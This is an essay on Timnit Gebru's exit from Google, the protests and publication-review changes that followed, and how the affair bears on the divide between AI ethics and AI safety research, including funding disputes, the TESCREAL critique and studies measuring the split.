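Google can reasonably argue that Gebru resigned. She said she would leave unless the company met her terms, and it declined them. An employee who sets an ultimatum risks that the employer will let her leave rather than agree to it.

But Gebru had proposed to stay for a while and hand over her team, and Google refused because of her conduct, which is normally a reason for dismissing someone, not for accepting a resignation. Dean's message to staff doesn't mention that Kacholia had brought the departure forward. Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin later wrote that Google said it had "accepted and expedited" the resignation, which at least acknowledges that the company chose the timing. Bengio, her direct manager, knew nothing of any resignation, according to Vice, and her team wrote that he was "stunned." Gebru told NPR that her team had coined the verb "resignated"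 for what Google did to her.

Vice also wrote that California treats workers as fired if they announce a resignation date and the employer then ends their job immediately. The article cites no statute or court decision, and the rule as Vice describes it doesn't quite fit, because Gebru had not given a date. This hardly helps Google, though, since a conditional promise to leave on a date still to be agreed is even less like a finished resignation. Whether the law counts her departure as a firing or a resignation may also matter less than it seemed in the public argument. Employment in California is generally "at will," so a company can dismiss people without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not illegal, such as discrimination.

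In ordinary language, Gebru threatened to resign and Google dismissed her before she did.

### Protests and Pichai's memo

Google Walkout for Real Change, which had organised the 2018 walkout, quickly published a petition. It accused Google of "unprecedented research censorship" and a "retaliatory firing," and demanded a fully public assessment and stronger commitments in the company's published research philosophy. Kahn (2020) reported in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* that more than 1,400 people had signed by the morning of Friday 4 December. Five days later, The Verge counted more than 2,300 Google employees and 3,700 supporters from outside the company.

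On 9 December, chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote to all staff that Google had to take responsibility for the unhappy departure of "a prominent Black, female leader with immense talent." He apologised because her departure had made some employees doubt whether they belonged at the company, and promised a review of the events that would consider "de-escalation strategies" and new processes. He did not say that Google had fired her or that it had been wrong to do so, and he did not mention the paper. Gebru replied on Twitter that this was far from an apology.

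A week later the remaining members of the Ethical AI team asked Pichai for an apology, Gebru's reinstatement and Kacholia's reassignment. Gebru did not return. Nine Democratic members of Congress wrote to Pichai, questioning his commitment to preventing harm from AI. Some academics refused to review Google's papers, and the organisers of the conference that had accepted the Stochastic Parrots paper dropped Google as a sponsor. Luke Stark of the University of Western Ontario, who studies AI's social effects, declined a $60,000 Google grant.

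David Baker, a director who had been at Google for 16 years, resigned in protest. Bengio left for Apple. Dean admitted in a May 2021 interview that the company had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. He stayed until 2026, when he and several other senior researchers left. The technology writer Siegler called their departures "massive" news.

### How Google's publication rules changed

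Later in December 2020, Dave and Dastin reported that Google had tightened its control over research before the dispute with Gebru. According to three employees, in June Google added a review of "sensitive topics" to its standard check for things like trade secrets. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis, categorising people by race or politics, or bias in Google's own services. The list also included the oil industry, China, religion and self-driving vehicles.

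The reporters found at least three cases in which Google had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. One involved a paper on recommendation systems, the software that picks what people see on services like YouTube. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone." They had warned in a draft that such systems can promote "disinformation, discriminatory or otherwise unfair results." In the published version, they wrote that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content." They also removed every reference to Google's products.

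Another paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Its authors deleted a discussion of the legal risks after more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers. This was probably the paper whose treatment Carlini had compared to "Big Brother."

Dave and Dastin could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review. But they found that Google's reviewers sometimes objected to a paper's tone, and Gebru's notes record a complaint that hers was too bleak. This weakens Dean's account of an ordinary quality check, though all the papers Dave and Dastin described were published.

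Google announced new rules when its review of Gebru's exit ended in February 2021. Dean promised researchers firmer guidance on the company's "research goals and priorities." A Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from in-house lawyers, product teams and other specialists. Google put its responsible-AI groups, including what remained of Gebru's, under Marian Croak, the executive who had asked to see the paper. It also said it would change how it handled sensitive departures.

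Earlier consultation could have spared Gebru the surprise of being ordered to retract a paper that Google had already approved. But it would also have involved product teams in research on their own products before the authors had written a draft. Simonite reports no new rule that would have entitled Gebru to appeal or to know who had objected.

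## How the affair affected the split between AI ethics and AI safety

Platformer published Gebru's email together with Dean's reply, and neither mentions AI safety or existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Any effect on the split between AI ethics and AI safety therefore came later, mostly through what Gebru did after she left Google.

### A division older than the email

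Gebru had already taken a side in 2016 with her Facebook remark about machines taking over the world. *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (Metz, 2021) also quotes her warning in the same post that if the field kept excluding people, its technology would "benefit a few while harming a great many."

The split predated Gebru's email. Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today." *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) divided AI experts into "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed ways to reconcile them. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) also described two seemingly separate communities and called the separation a mistake. It argued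 that current research directions and policies could affect long-term outcomes, and that people working on present problems could learn from the other group's forecasting.

The main complaint against AI safety, that it distracts from present harms, was in print four years before the email. Early coverage of the affair did not connect it to this complaint. Metz presented the departures of Gebru and Mitchell as the moment when a long dispute about bias became public, and did not mention AI safety researchers.

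### Mitchell's dismissal and the reaction outside Google

Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021, the same day it announced the results of its review of Gebru's exit. Kahn (2021) reported in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* that Mitchell had used automated software to search emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Google locked Mitchell out of its network about five weeks before firing her. It said she had removed confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell had publicly blamed racism and sexism for Gebru's firing, and Mitchell's union said it was concerned that Google was retaliating against her.

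Most companies would treat copying colleagues' private data as a serious offence, so Google may have had adequate grounds. But it had removed both leaders of its Ethical AI team in under three months, and people outside the company judged the two cases together.

A little over a week later, the conference that had accepted the Stochastic Parrots paper suspended Google's sponsorship. Michael Ekstrand, who helped run its sponsorship programme, told VentureBeat that keeping Google as a sponsor would not be "in the best interests of the community." Gebru had co-founded the conference and Mitchell was one of its programme chairs, so the organisers were not disinterested, though Ekstrand said Gebru took no part in the decision. The suspension was limited to 2021, and DeepMind, another Google company, was also a sponsor.

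Luke Stark, who refused the $60,000 grant, had applied in November 2020 because he thought Google was building a "potentially industry-leading ethical AI team." According to KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money*, Google said he was the first person to turn down any of the more than 6,500 grants it had given in 15 years. Hardly anyone had followed him, and Stark acknowledged that many academics could not afford to do the same. Vijay Chidambaram, a computer scientist in Texas who had received $30,000 from Google in 2018, said he would no longer accept its money. Two academics stayed away from a robotics event. The organisers of ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, remained open to Google's sponsorship.

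In May 2021, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) announced that they were ending Google's sponsorship. The three groups support under-represented researchers, and Gebru had co-founded Black in AI. They also condemned the dismissal of April Christina Curley, a Black diversity recruiter, and offered to meet Google's leaders.

Some employees left as well. KTVZ's *Two Google employees quit over AI researcher Timnit Gebru’s exit* quotes David Baker, who said Gebru's departure had "extinguished my desire to continue as a Googler." Vinesh Kannan, a software engineer, said he left over the treatment of Gebru and Curley. Bengio's reasons are less clear. Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021) reported that Gebru and Mitchell considered him an ally, and that Google had moved their former team to Croak before he resigned in April. But his farewell email mentioned neither woman, according to The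 Daily Star's *High-ranking researcher resigns from Google AI team*.

These protests targeted Google, and none of the protesters blamed AI safety researchers. Still, the affair gave people in AI ethics a strong reason to doubt that a company could employ its own critics. That doubt applies equally to AI safety, since companies that build advanced AI also employ many of the people who study its dangers.

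### An institute outside the industry

Gebru founded DAIR in December 2021. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, an organisation that helps AI workers raise concerns, wrote a case study of her departure from Google, *Timnit Gebru*, which puts DAIR's funding at more than $3.7 million. The money came from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center.

One of the first projects used satellite images to study apartheid's lasting effects on the geography of South Africa. Gebru told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2022), that Raesetje Sefala, the project's research fellow, had grown up in a township and was not "studying some other community and swooping in." At a Stanford event, Gebru contrasted this kind of work with the industry's pursuit of models that can do everything. "I'm totally against that," she said, according to Stanford HAI,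 adding that "we have to work context by context, community by community."

This disagreement with AI safety is deeper than the one about priorities. Many safety researchers expect companies to build general systems and ask how to control those systems, while Gebru thinks companies should not build them.

DAIR also let her say so without a publication review. It is hard to imagine Google's lawyers approving what she wrote next.

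### Money and the distraction argument

In November 2022, Gebru published an essay in Wired titled "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety.'" Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its wealthiest supporters had made AI safety a priority. One of those supporters, Sam Bankman-Fried, had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed a few weeks before the essay was published.

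Gebru argued that the movement's donors were paying for research on a hypothetical AI catastrophe while also financing companies racing to build larger models. In her view, this drew money and talent away from helping people AI was already harming, and made the race look responsible. FTX, for example, had invested about $500 million in Anthropic, an AI company founded by people worried about safety.

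Safety researchers can answer that the source of the money doesn't determine whether the danger exists. AI ethics also has a funding problem. VentureBeat cited an analysis that found nearly 60% of researchers at four prominent universities had taken money from large technology companies. But these points don't answer all of Gebru's argument. A safety-minded donor who helps start another company that builds powerful models may increase the danger, and people within AI safety have long argued about this.

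The dispute became more public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited the Stochastic Parrots paper. Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell replied that the letter drew attention to imagined machine minds and away from the companies that were exploiting workers, copying data and concentrating power. They agreed with some of its proposals, including watermarks for machine-made content, which their own paper had suggested.

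A pause would have restrained the companies Gebru was criticising, so the two sides might have supported it for different reasons. But her side feared that the letter's description of AI would do lasting damage, because lawmakers who believe a machine is about to become an independent power may pay less attention to the people who own it.

### Hinton's comparison and the size of the stakes

Later in 2023, Rolling Stone asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had just left Google, about the risks Gebru had described. Hinton replied that digital intelligence replacing humans was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination." *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes this remark and one by Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, Tegmark said that after extinction "all these other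 issues cease to even matter."

Both answers rest on the idea that a large enough disaster deserves attention even if it is unlikely. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to eight million deaths. The philosophical essay *Big bang, low bar* (2024) defends this principle against a *Nature* editorial calling for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday." On this view, critics who dismiss existential risk as speculative still have to show that its probability is tiny or that nothing useful can be done about it.

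This is probably the best reply to the distraction argument. It can justify some research on extinction, but it doesn't show how much money that research should get or that present harms should wait. The probabilities are also very uncertain, and are often estimated by people whose work depends on them. Silva and Oduro make the more basic objection that somebody has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. They argue that racism against Black people has been catastrophic by any reasonable standard, yet AI safety researchers classify it as bias.

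### The TESCREAL paper

Gebru's most sweeping criticism appeared in the journal First Monday in 2024, in an article written with Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to technology transforming humanity or spreading it through space. Rationalism here means an online community devoted to better reasoning, and longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority.

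Gebru and Torres claim that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and inherited its habit of ranking people by intelligence. In Silva and Oduro's summary of the argument, the movements promise a utopia and warn of an apocalypse, and both beliefs push their followers to build superintelligence first. Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly establish that a system meant to do anything is safe, because engineers test a product against a defined purpose and known conditions of use, and such a system has neither. They recommend narrower systems with specified tasks.

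The historical argument is the weaker of the two. An idea may be correct even if some of its early supporters held eugenic beliefs, and the acronym groups people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible with people who want to prohibit it. Many safety researchers belong to none of the seven movements. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, write that equating AI safety with existential risk troubles researchers who work on safe systems but reject that outlook, and has created "a divisive and sometimes unhealthy atmosphere."

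The engineering argument is harder to answer, and safety researchers accept much of it. They too worry that tests can't cover everything a general system might do. Their disagreement is mostly about the remedy, because companies are building such systems anyway. General-purpose models have also advanced far beyond 2020's GPT-3, so calling powerful AI imaginary has become less convincing. Gebru's objections about who controls the technology still apply if it is powerful.

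### What researchers have measured

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the split. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics, and mapped who had written with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of safety and ethics authors, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

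The separation seems real, but the 83.1% figure may exaggerate it. The same keyword method classified 51% of these authors as "mixed" because their papers used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also say that a few people hold the network together, since the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the communities. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from the network's overall structure.

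Their references offer some indirect evidence about Gebru's influence. They cite her Wired essay for the argument that existential risk diverts resources. They also cite the Stochastic Parrots paper as a criticism of the long-term philosophy behind AI safety, although it contains no argument about existential risk. By 2025, some readers evidently associated the paper with the dispute over existential risk.

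Silva and Oduro had a language model sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers increased from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers stayed at roughly 5–7% throughout and numbered 1,213 in 2025, when safety papers overtook them. The share of safety papers rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. ChatGPT had recently made language models famous, which is a much more likely cause of that rise than Gebru's departure from Google more than two years earlier.

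Papers in the two fields also covered different subjects. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this contrast is partly a result of their definitions, because they classified most research on social bias as ethics. More surprisingly, only 28 safety papers dealt mainly with control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Most safety papers were about subjects like interpreting models' inner workings or finding ways to break their safeguards.

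Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reached a similar conclusion using a broader definition. They reviewed 383 papers from a search that ended in November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and few papers discussed existential risk directly. But they mostly excluded papers without peer review and left out online forums, where much of the writing on existential risk appears, so their review represents academic AI safety better than it represents the movement Gebru criticised.

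*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction argument in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI catastrophe, while others read about present harms or benefits, or read nothing. The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which remained higher than concern about catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the effect was borderline statistically significant and did not recur in the third.

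This is good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make ordinary readers forget about bias or lost jobs. It doesn't test Gebru's main claim, which was about donors, researchers and governments. These groups have fixed budgets and limited time, so they may have to choose between problems even if the public can worry about both.

None of these studies can isolate the effect of Gebru's exit. That would require data from well before December 2020 and a comparable group that the affair did not affect. Both conference studies begin in 2020, and Roytburg and Miller combine all six years. FTX's collapse, ChatGPT's release and the pause letter later came within five months of one another, and any of them could have widened the split. The affair's influence is easier to see in particular people. For example, Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 article by Gebru's former teammate Alex Hanna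 and co-author Bender as a source of the distraction argument.

### Protection for people who speak up

The two communities have come closest to agreeing about how companies treat employees who raise concerns. After Gebru's dismissal, experts told VentureBeat that it could lead to support for stronger whistleblower laws, and Gebru spoke about unions as protection for AI researchers.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism, to set up anonymous channels for concerns, and not to retaliate against people who go public when those channels fail. Hinton endorsed it. The signatories listed existing inequality and misinformation as risks, along with human extinction. Their demands closely resemble what Gebru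 wanted in 2020, when she asked who had objected to her paper and called for outside pressure, though that doesn't prove her case inspired them.

California enacted some whistleblower protections in September 2025 with SB 53, which applies to developers of the most powerful models. It protects employees whose job is to manage serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to certain people within the company. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law would almost certainly not have protected Gebru, because her paper was about bias, energy use and misleading text, and she complained to a mailing list. Both communities support protecting whistleblowers, but SB 53 is limited to the harms that AI safety emphasises.

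AIWI defines the problem more broadly. It lists Gebru's case under "Suppression of Knowledge on AI Risks" and describes her as an advocate of "safer AI development." It found no sign that she had legal support in the dispute over the paper, and it uses her story to encourage other employees to seek advice.

### Gebru's position in 2026

On 30 September 2026, Gebru received the Right Livelihood Award, an international prize founded in 1980 for work towards a more just and peaceful world. The foundation honoured her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for technology "rooted in justice, lived experience and human agency", according to Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026). She was one of four recipients from 200 nominations, according to ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026). The foundation's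 director, Ole von Uexkull, said the winners were changing rules that powerful men, from autocrats to the leaders of Silicon Valley, had expected to set themselves.

The award recognises the concerns she had at Google, which she now directs at the whole industry. DAIR has continued in the same direction with Possible Futures, an event and blog where, according to Tech Policy Press, people imagine technology built around communities' needs. Her criticism of AI safety also remains influential. In November 2026, Silva and Oduro relied on the TESCREAL paper for their account of where AI safety came from. Silva did most of that work on a fellowship at Black in AI Safety & Ethics.
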